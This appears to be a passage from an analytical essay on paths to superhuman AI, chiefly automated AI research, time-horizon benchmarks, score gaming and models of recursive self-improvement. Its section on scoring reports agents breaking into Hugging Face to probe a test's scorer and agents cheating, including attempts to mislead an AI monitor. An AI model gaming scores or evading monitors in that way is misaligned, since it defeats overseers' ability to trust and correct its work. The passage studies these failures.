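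Emulation seemed to have a compensating advantage in 2008, when Sandberg and Bostrom considered its goal well defined and nobody had a clear measure of how far away AI was. The goal is still clear, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that emulation researchers lack standard ways of judging their models. AI developers now have many tests, as well as customers who notice when a system fails. AI therefore has the advantage in measuring the next step, although none of these tests shows how far away greater-than-human intelligence is.

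The routes also affect each other. AI already traces neurons for brain maps and designs proteins, and AI that could do independent research might solve the remaining problems of emulation within a few years. Partial results from emulation might in turn show AI developers how the brain learns. Enhanced scientists could contribute to either, but genetic enhancement would take decades to produce them. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, describes the routes as concurrent and interacting. If one fails, another may work, and he counts the number of possible routes as one of the strongest reasons to expect the Singularity.

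A planner who wants the Singularity as soon as possible has strong reason to choose AI, because it is likely to arrive before brain emulation or enhancement and would probably speed up both. Someone who cares more about what kind of mind comes first may reasonably choose differently.

### Whether a mind based on a human would be safer

Yudkowsky, who now wants a halt to advanced AI, hopes people with enhanced intelligence could later work out how to build it safely. An enhanced person would have grown up among other people and still have a human body and human emotions. Enhancement could also happen slowly enough for everyone else to respond.

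Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer, but in 1993 he concluded that it was not. He cited a reviewer's objection that enhancing individuals would create a rather sinister elite. He also argued that evolution had shaped humans for deadly competition, so a mind designed from scratch might be kinder. By 2010, he thought that extreme enhancement would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, but he still saw an advantage in a gradual version.

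The possibility of a kinder AI is a weak reason to choose AI unless someone knows how to build one. The worry about an elite is more serious, because it applies even if enhancement works as intended. Enhanced people might also use their intelligence to build an unsafe AI sooner. Yudkowsky's proposal therefore depends as much on halting AI as on enhancing people.

A similar argument supports emulation. We know much more about a living person's motives than about the motives of a new kind of machine, and the people in charge could choose to emulate someone others trust. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI with a brain-like structure would be easier to align with human values.

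But anyone with enough computers could run thousands of copies of an emulated person at high speed, and could edit them, which has never been possible with a human. A small error in the scan might change the person's character but leave their skills intact. Sandberg and Bostrom planned to study such risks in large mammals before emulating a human, but even if an emulated monkey behaved normally, we would know little about whether a person's moral judgement would survive.

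Work on emulation might also produce AI before it produces an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom list AI among the uses for partial results. Developers could learn how the brain's circuits recognise patterns or acquire skills long before anyone could copy a whole person, and build an AI that learned like a human but without any particular human's values. That would remove the main reason for choosing emulation. A planner could respond by keeping some findings secret, but this would slow a field that has only a few hundred people.

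Brain emulation and enhancement cannot protect anyone from unsafe AI if AI reaches superhuman intelligence first, and AI is now well ahead. A plan that relies on either of them for safety needs a way to slow or stop AI development, possibly for decades. Without one, the plan might still help patients and advance neuroscience, but it would be unlikely to change which technology reaches superhuman intelligence first.

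| Route | Next step | Main obstacle | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI from scratch | Do long, unfamiliar tasks reliably, including physical ones | Nobody knows how to make a greater-than-human AI reliably safe | Strong exam results and commercial use, but robots lag behind |
| Whole brain emulation | Produce a validated emulation of a worm, fish or fly | Researchers cannot yet infer what neurons do from their structure | Complete fly maps, and about 0.2% of a mouse brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues |
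| Implanted interfaces | Give a healthy person an ability that ordinary devices cannot | Thinking may be slower than the connection | Paralysed patients control cursors and produce speech |
| Genetic enhancement | Show that selection works as predicted in children | Small gains, and about 25 years per generation | Companies sell predictions, with an expected gain of a few IQ points |
| Molecular nanotechnology (as a tool) | Build artificial molecular machines that make useful products | Current machines are slow and make very little | Designed proteins and a slow artificial counterpart of the ribosome |

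## The technology the AI route needs next

OpenAI has published the clearest chain of steps on the AI route. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two internal goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of graphics chips, and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might fail completely to meet them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also gave the dates on a livestream.

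The intern would work on tasks people choose and define, while the researcher would take on whole projects. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reports that Pachocki pictures the researcher as "a whole research lab in a data center", with many AI agents working together. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor. OpenAI says people would still supervise the researcher. It has not published a test for whether the system exists.

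### The claim that the intern exists

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as an AI that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* points out that the announcement came a day after OpenAI acknowledged another incident of "misalignment", in which its AI did something its developers did not intend.

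OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and measured the results. An AI classifier reviewed OpenAI researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours of human work.

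A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) followed on 18 November. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for two- to four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four- to eight-hour tasks. OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement may have come from researchers giving agents different tasks, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) also reports this caveat.

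These figures describe a useful assistant, but the definition is loose enough that OpenAI could have claimed success earlier or later, because it sets no success rate and no limit on how much direction people may give. It also mentions tasks that take a few days, whereas the figures above only go up to eight hours. A stricter milestone might require the system to complete 80% of unfamiliar three-day tasks without help, with people outside the company choosing the tasks and judging the results.

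An intern that fails half the time can still save work if its supervisor notices the failures. The 2028 system would have much less supervision, so it would have to be more reliable and do some of the supervisor's job itself.

### Reliable work on long tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

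P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where P is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person time t, and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is ½, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon describes the task's length for a person, and the AI may finish much sooner.

The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a page on a private website, lists both from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

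| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The intervals are wide, so the true difference is uncertain. The 80% figure is more relevant to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

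Even an 80% success rate is low for a system that works alone. For Opus 4.6, (70/720)ᵏ = ¼, so k = ln 4 ÷ ln(720/70) ≈ 0.59. On this curve, the model would complete about 66% of four-hour tasks and would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of about 20 seconds. The data don't justify taking the 20-second figure literally, but it shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises.

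METR's suite has too few hard tasks to measure the best models reliably. To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and the best models now complete most of the long ones. For Opus 4.6, the upper limit is 60.6 hours because the suite has too few tasks of that length to rule it out. Adding more is slow and expensive, since skilled people have to spend days on each. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 16 hours in spring 2026.

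The estimates also depend on which tasks METR includes. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The models had not changed, but the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Multiplying the horizon by ten is also harder at some points on the scale than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Anyone who extrapolates the horizon to 2028 assumes that difficulty doesn't rise more steeply among tasks of weeks or months, where nobody has measured it.

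In November, METR responded to the ceiling with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and shows that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

AI agents do less well on real research tasks than on METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used Google's and OpenAI's own data to estimate 80% horizons of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests. He calculated that projections from benchmarks were 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks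 by how long they take people with general skills, and a specialist may work up to ten times faster. The gap also looks smaller at lower reliability. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, their 50% horizon is probably about two hours.

Suppose a project consists of ten tasks of two to four hours, and an agent completes each with probability 0.46 but never notices a failure. The project succeeds with probability 0.46¹⁰ ≈ 0.0004. If the agent always notices its failures and can make up to three attempts at each task, its chance of completing a task rises to 1 − 0.54³ ≈ 0.84, and its chance of completing the project rises to about 0.18. Real failures are not independent, since an agent that misunderstands a task may misunderstand it three times. But the example shows that a system can become much better at long projects by learning to recognise its own mistakes,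 even if it makes as many as before.

### Experiment engineering

To test an idea about AI, a system has to write training code, start a run on the right chips, notice when something breaks, and fix it. AI has advanced furthest in this component.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has used one such task for several generations of models. The model is given working code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors, and has to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the result. By Anthropic's own figures, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

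The task suits AI well because each change can be judged quickly by a single number. The original code also leaves a lot of room for improvement. Engineers have spent years tuning the code that trains the largest models, so a 52-fold gain is unlikely there.

OpenAI's November figures vary considerably by type of work. Some of the breakdown comes from two press accounts, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) and a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

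| Work that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The agents were more than twice as successful at watching training runs as at starting them, although a human engineer who can watch a run can usually start one too. OpenAI therefore cannot treat a high score on one kind of engineering as evidence that agents are ready for another.

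*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best outside evidence. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables is given data that no longer resemble its earlier data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model, rented graphics chips and full access to the internet.

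The agents succeeded at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. In one run, four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found and fixed the fault. People had to repair one bug in the software that connected the model to its tools, but they did not help with the experiments. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about technical failures expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

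### Choosing questions and judging results

The two papers' original authors then graded the agents' versions and rejected both. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got 2 and the paper on tables got 1. The graders thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own, but the problems began when early experiments failed.

The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within about ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on tables tried several possible signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

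The agents had been told to get reviews from other AI systems, and these reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found. In about fifteen rounds, an agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

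Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. This agent had the opposite problem with money, spending its $3,000 in just over two days. It used some better data, but still ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They published the reviews for others to check, along with logs for the paper that was already public. The team could not test the strongest model Anthropic offered at the time, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research, and stronger models have since appeared. The result should therefore count as a measurement from mid-2026 and needs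 repeating.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its latest models came from. They credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, Infobae reports. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still named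 only people.

These are recollections from a small group inside the company, but they suggest that AI is beginning to contribute to ideas through conversation before it can run a project alone. Much of AI development may also need less originality than a good conference paper, since a company can improve a model considerably by trying many small changes and keeping those that raise a score. If so, the 2028 system might need less judgement than Kirgis and colleagues tested for, but it would depend even more on scores that measure improvement well.

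### Scoring that systems cannot game

A system that runs hundreds of experiments needs a score to identify which ones worked. It will tend to find anything that raises that score, including mistakes in the scoring.

OpenAI had a serious incident in July 2026, when agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigators later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. This is a problem for automating research, because the agents that are best at finding weaknesses in software may also be the best at finding them in the software that scores them.

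Human reviewers are not an easy substitute. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that get in. AI reviewers are cheaper, but nobody knows how good they are. Those in the experiment rejected two bad papers, but that doesn't show whether they would accept good ones.

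Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, show how much protection even a fairly simple score needs. They had agents look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. The behaviours included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each behaviour, the agents had to improve several tests at once. On each test b, the score was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

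closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If an agent closed 60% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third, the ordinary average would be 40%, but the geometric mean would be (0.6 × 0.6 × 0)^(1/3) = 0. An agent therefore could not do well by exploiting one easy test. When the researchers did let agents work on a single test, the improvements did not carry over to others.

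Further safeguards prevented the agents from seeing the test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to one whole test. Each agent had to describe its method in writing before seeing any results, so that it could not change the explanation afterwards. An AI monitor compared the description with the code. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

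Agents still cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, they resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In 10, they built training data that imitated a test, and in 8 they tried to mislead the monitor (some cases involved more than one of these). None of Chen and colleagues' best reported methods came from cheating. They acknowledge that their agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, and that the 39 cases are only the ones they caught.

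A plan for 2028 would need equally good scores for much less tidy work, such as judging whether a surprising result is real or whether a new line of research is worth a year's work. People would probably have to build many of these scores themselves, because agents do poorly at building test environments.

### Chips and electricity

An automated researcher needs chips to run on and chips for its experiments. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues trained small models for about 30 minutes each on a single Nvidia H200 chip. At that rate, the roughly 150 methods they scored for one behaviour took about 75 chip-hours. If each test instead needed 1,000 chips for a day, the same search would take 150 × 1,000 × 24 = 3.6 million chip-hours, 48,000 times as many. A company can let its agents run thousands of small experiments, but only a few at the scale of its largest models.

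Agent work is also becoming expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 worth a day in mid-August 2026 and $2,400 a day in October, at the prices the company charges customers. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day. These are OpenAI's own figures, and its prices are probably well above its costs. But agents and experiments use the same kinds of chips, so a laboratory that runs more agents may have less computing power left to test their ideas.

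Altman's "hundreds of thousands" of chips allows a rough estimate of the electricity this requires. An H200 uses up to 700 watts, and its share of the servers, networking and cooling roughly doubles that. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 300,000 chips would need 420 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station. Newer chips each use more power but do more work per watt.

Chips, buildings and power connections have long delivery times, so most of the capacity for March 2028 must come from projects already under way. This makes the physical requirement easier to plan than research judgement, because an engineer can say how many megawatts a site will have in 18 months, though it is harder to say how many an automated researcher will need. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as agents remove other limits. METR spent part of 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data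 and found no sign of a major obstacle in computing, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but it had no confidence in that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version.

### Checking and correcting successor systems

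If AI systems design their successors, somebody has to make sure that each new system does what people want. This work is part of alignment research, and companies hope to automate it too, because human researchers may not be able to keep up.

Chen and colleagues have produced the best evidence so far that AI can do some of this work. Their agents found training methods that reduced each of the ten kinds of bad behaviour in the study. The improvements also appeared on the test that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models did better in almost every case in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

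Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each on their own ideas. For the seven behaviours these participants worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the participants could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct contest. They suggest that people build the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the participants were paid $150 an hour.

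One experiment came closer to having a system correct its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score to 65%, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Two of the three researchers were at Anthropic, one of them through its fellowship programme, and the third was at the University of California, Berkeley, so this is largely Anthropic's own result.

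Sonnet 5's score of 65% covers only the ten behaviours it was trying to improve, so it does not show that Sonnet 5 did nine-tenths of Anthropic's alignment work. Nobody checked whether the improvements would survive further training, and a developer would also want to know about faults that nobody has thought to test for. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may appear only after an AI has worked independently for days. Agents could not try hundreds of remedies for such a failure in two days, so methods for correcting AI might improve more slowly than AI itself.

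*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the risk that an AI doing alignment research honestly, rather than sabotaging it, makes a systematic mistake that neither people nor other AIs notice. The developers would then release the AI's successor with false confidence. This would be worse than if the AI honestly failed to find a way to align its successor, because everyone would at least know about that failure. The mistake could go unnoticed because alignment research includes questions whose answers are hard to check, such as whether the available evidence is enough to call a system safe.

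The agents in the NeurIPS experiment made this kind of mistake when they drew a general conclusion from a few weak tests. Experts who had spent months on the same questions reviewed their work and could see what was wrong. There may be no such experts for research on a system more capable than any before it.

A planner could prepare for this by giving AI systems research problems in which people have hidden a known flaw, and measuring how often the AI finds it. The same exercise would show how often human reviewers miss a flaw in an AI's work. Developers can start making both measurements now with their current systems.

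### Where the components stand

OpenAI has not published numerical targets for March 2028. The last column lists what a system would need to complete whole research projects with little supervision.

| Component | Present measure | Who measured it | What the 2028 milestone would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable work on long tasks | 35% unaided success on tasks of four to eight hours (October 2026) | OpenAI, on its own work | High success on projects of weeks or months, including noticing and repairing failures |
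| Experiment engineering | From 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for code that runs finished models | OpenAI, on its own work | Consistently high success on every kind of engineering that a project needs |
| Choosing questions and judging results | Two papers, graded 2/6 and 1/6 | Kirgis and colleagues, with the original authors | Original results that independent experts accept, and dropping bad approaches in time |
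| Scoring that systems cannot game | Cheating detected in 2.4% of attempts | Chen and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic | Scores for open-ended work that hold up against systems actively looking for weaknesses |
| Chips and electricity | $2,400 of agent use a day for the median researcher | OpenAI, at its own list prices | Enough capacity for both the agents and large experiments, mostly from sites already under construction |
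| Checking and correcting successors | 65% on ten known behaviours, against 72% for the released model | Chen and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic | Methods that find unknown faults in a more capable system, and tests of how often they miss one |

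## Whether each step speeds up the next

Unlike the first stage of a rocket, an automated AI researcher could do much of the work on the milestones after it. Good's ultraintelligent machine and Yudkowsky's Elisson had the same role. A planner therefore can't date the last steps by adding up how long people would need for each, because the time a step takes depends on how good the previous system is at research and how much harder the remaining problems have become.

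### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. But a machine could design a slightly better successor, and the next improvement could then take twice as long. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) centers on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942.

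In that reactor, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the output doubled every two minutes. Fermi could control it because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, as fission products decayed. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same multiplication on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone planning around self-improving AI likewise needs to know how much further improvement each round produces and how long a round takes.

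Yudkowsky described a case of poor returns, in which an AI puts w units of work into improving itself and gets back only log(w). With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work return 6.908. If the AI reinvests that gain, the return rises to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

The economist Robin Hanson expects better returns than this, but he expects them to be spread across the whole economy. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that tools have always improved other tools. Better computers help engineers design better factory machines, which help make better computers, and thousands of firms share the gains. A project that improves only its own tools misses most of these gains. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose laboratory in the 1960s built tools to help it build better tools. The laboratory was very inventive, but it never outgrew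 the rest of the industry.

On this view, AI would make the economy grow much faster without putting any one AI far ahead. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson predicted an economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. The world economy now takes about two decades to double.

Yudkowsky replied that the people who invented agriculture, science and computers could never use the profits to enlarge their brains, while an AI could. He also pointed out that large gains in intelligence did not take longer and longer to evolve in human ancestors. The evolutionary record is weak evidence about AI research, since evolution and programmers search in very different ways. Yudkowsky called his short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

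AI companies now fit parts of both accounts. They depend on other firms for chips and electricity, as Hanson would expect, but they also use their own AI to improve their software, which Engelbart's tools could do only to a small extent.

### A model of the loop

Economists can write the disagreement as an equation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A halves the computing power needed for a given ability. Let S be research effort. The growth rate of A is then

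g = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

where c sets the overall speed. Doubling the research effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Doubling A divides the growth rate by 2^β, because the easy improvements have gone. If β is above zero and research effort stays the same, progress slows down.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so S grows in proportion to A. The equation becomes

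g = c × A^(λ−β)

with a new constant c. Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of A takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. If λ − β is 0.1, that factor is about 0.933, and if the first doubling takes 12 months, ten take

12 × (1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + … + 0.933⁹) ≈ 90 months.

| λ − β | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 months | 6.4 months | 90 months |
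| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| −0.1 | 12 months | 22.4 months | 167 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient, and people have recently achieved nearly as much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, although research effort also rose steeply in those years.

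A small difference in λ − β matters more as time passes. At 0.1, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within about 15 years, much like Chalmers's example of machines that keep halving their design time, though physical limits would interrupt this growth before then. At −0.1, progress never stops but keeps slowing.

Falling research productivity therefore does not rule out an explosion. It only means that β is above zero, and the test is whether β is above λ. For chips, dividing the growth of chip density by the growth of research effort gives an estimate for λ/β of about 5 (35% ÷ 7%). Chip progress did not explode, because denser chips did not do the research that made the next ones denser.

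The worked numbers depend on several assumptions:

- AI does all the research from the start, including choosing the questions.
- More efficient software increases useful research effort in the same proportion.
- λ and β stay constant, and the software has no maximum efficiency.
- Experiments don't run short of computing power, and an improvement helps with the next one immediately.

Some parts of AI development can clearly improve only so much. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a system that runs two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the computing power, even reducing the improvable one's share to zero only doubles the overall efficiency. They call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because AI can't improve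 the rest.

### Scarce computing power and slow experiments

The assumption about computing power is probably the most doubtful. AI researchers learn mostly by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. Even a company with a million automated researchers could have too few chips to test their ideas.

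Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, and a company increases its research labour 100-fold with the same number of chips for experiments. How much its research effort rises depends on how easily labour can replace computing power:

- If either can fully replace the other, effort is the ordinary average of the two, (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5 times the starting level.
- If they are partial substitutes, effort might be the geometric mean, √(100 × 1) = 10 times.
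- If each is of little use without the other, effort might be the harmonic mean, 2/(1/100 + 1/1) ≈ 2 times, and even infinitely many researchers could not raise it further.

Using the geometric mean is enough to reverse the model's result. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the original loop accelerates. But if the supply of experiments is fixed, research effort grows only with √A, and the exponent falls from 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 to 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Each doubling then takes 15% longer than the last, and ten doublings take about 242 months instead of 90.

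Nobody knows which average is closest to the truth. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to find out by studying how AI companies divided their budgets between labour and computing power as the prices of each changed. They found that companies could easily replace computing power with labour in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

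The two versions differ on whether techniques discovered on small models also work on large ones, which a company could test. If they do, more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs and loosens the limit. If researchers have to test every idea at nearly full size, it doesn't. The results so far are mixed. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that better algorithms improved training efficiency 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the past improvement therefore appeared only because companies kept building larger models, and it might stop if the supply of chips stopped growing.

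Slow experiments lengthen the delay before an improvement makes researchers more productive. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates this delay, which is much like the delay from late neutrons in Fermi's reactor, from the strength of the feedback. It also treats the growing difficulty of the research as a separate quantity, similar to β above.

Suppose λ − β is 0.1, but training and testing prevent any doubling from taking less than nine months. The first five doublings speed up as before, and all later ones take nine months each. Ten doublings then take 97 months instead of 90, and twenty take 187 instead of 134. A minimum delay therefore gives planners little extra time to prepare early on, but it prevents the sudden finish that makes an explosion so hard to control.

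Hanson's economy-wide loop can also loosen the limit on computing power. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fullest model and find that it could in principle sustain acceleration even without better algorithms. They expect the loop to be slower because it requires building factories and power stations.

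### How much AI is speeding up its own development

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which describes its R&D Automation Index, a measure of how much of the company's research Claude does. The index applies a scale by the research group Epoch AI to Anthropic's internal records, such as Slack messages. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

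Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* AI was at least a close collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

The index rose very quickly, but it measures how much of the work Claude leads rather than how much faster research gets done. If Claude did 26% of a fixed list of tasks instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the list would take 74% as long, and research would be only 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also speeds up tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller if it leads mostly minor tasks.

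Output measures have a similar weakness. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If writing code had been half of an engineer's job and nothing else became faster, then by Amdahl's law an eightfold speed-up in coding would make the whole job 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8 times as fast. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human reviewers became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude wrote most of the code.

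AI is also less able to improve software that people have already worked on for a long time. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a recent record, and that they made only small contributions. By METR's rough estimate, each 1% gain would cost $2,500 in human labour, so the same budget spent on people would have bought about 4%. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps people pick apples. The robot saves a lot of work on the low branches, but its early harvest is a poor guide to how it will do higher up.

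### Anthropic's doubled pace

Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). When the company published its index in September, it had found no sustained doubling. It estimated that month that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

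METR published a higher estimate in November, at the end of its 11-week investigation of Anthropic. The scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

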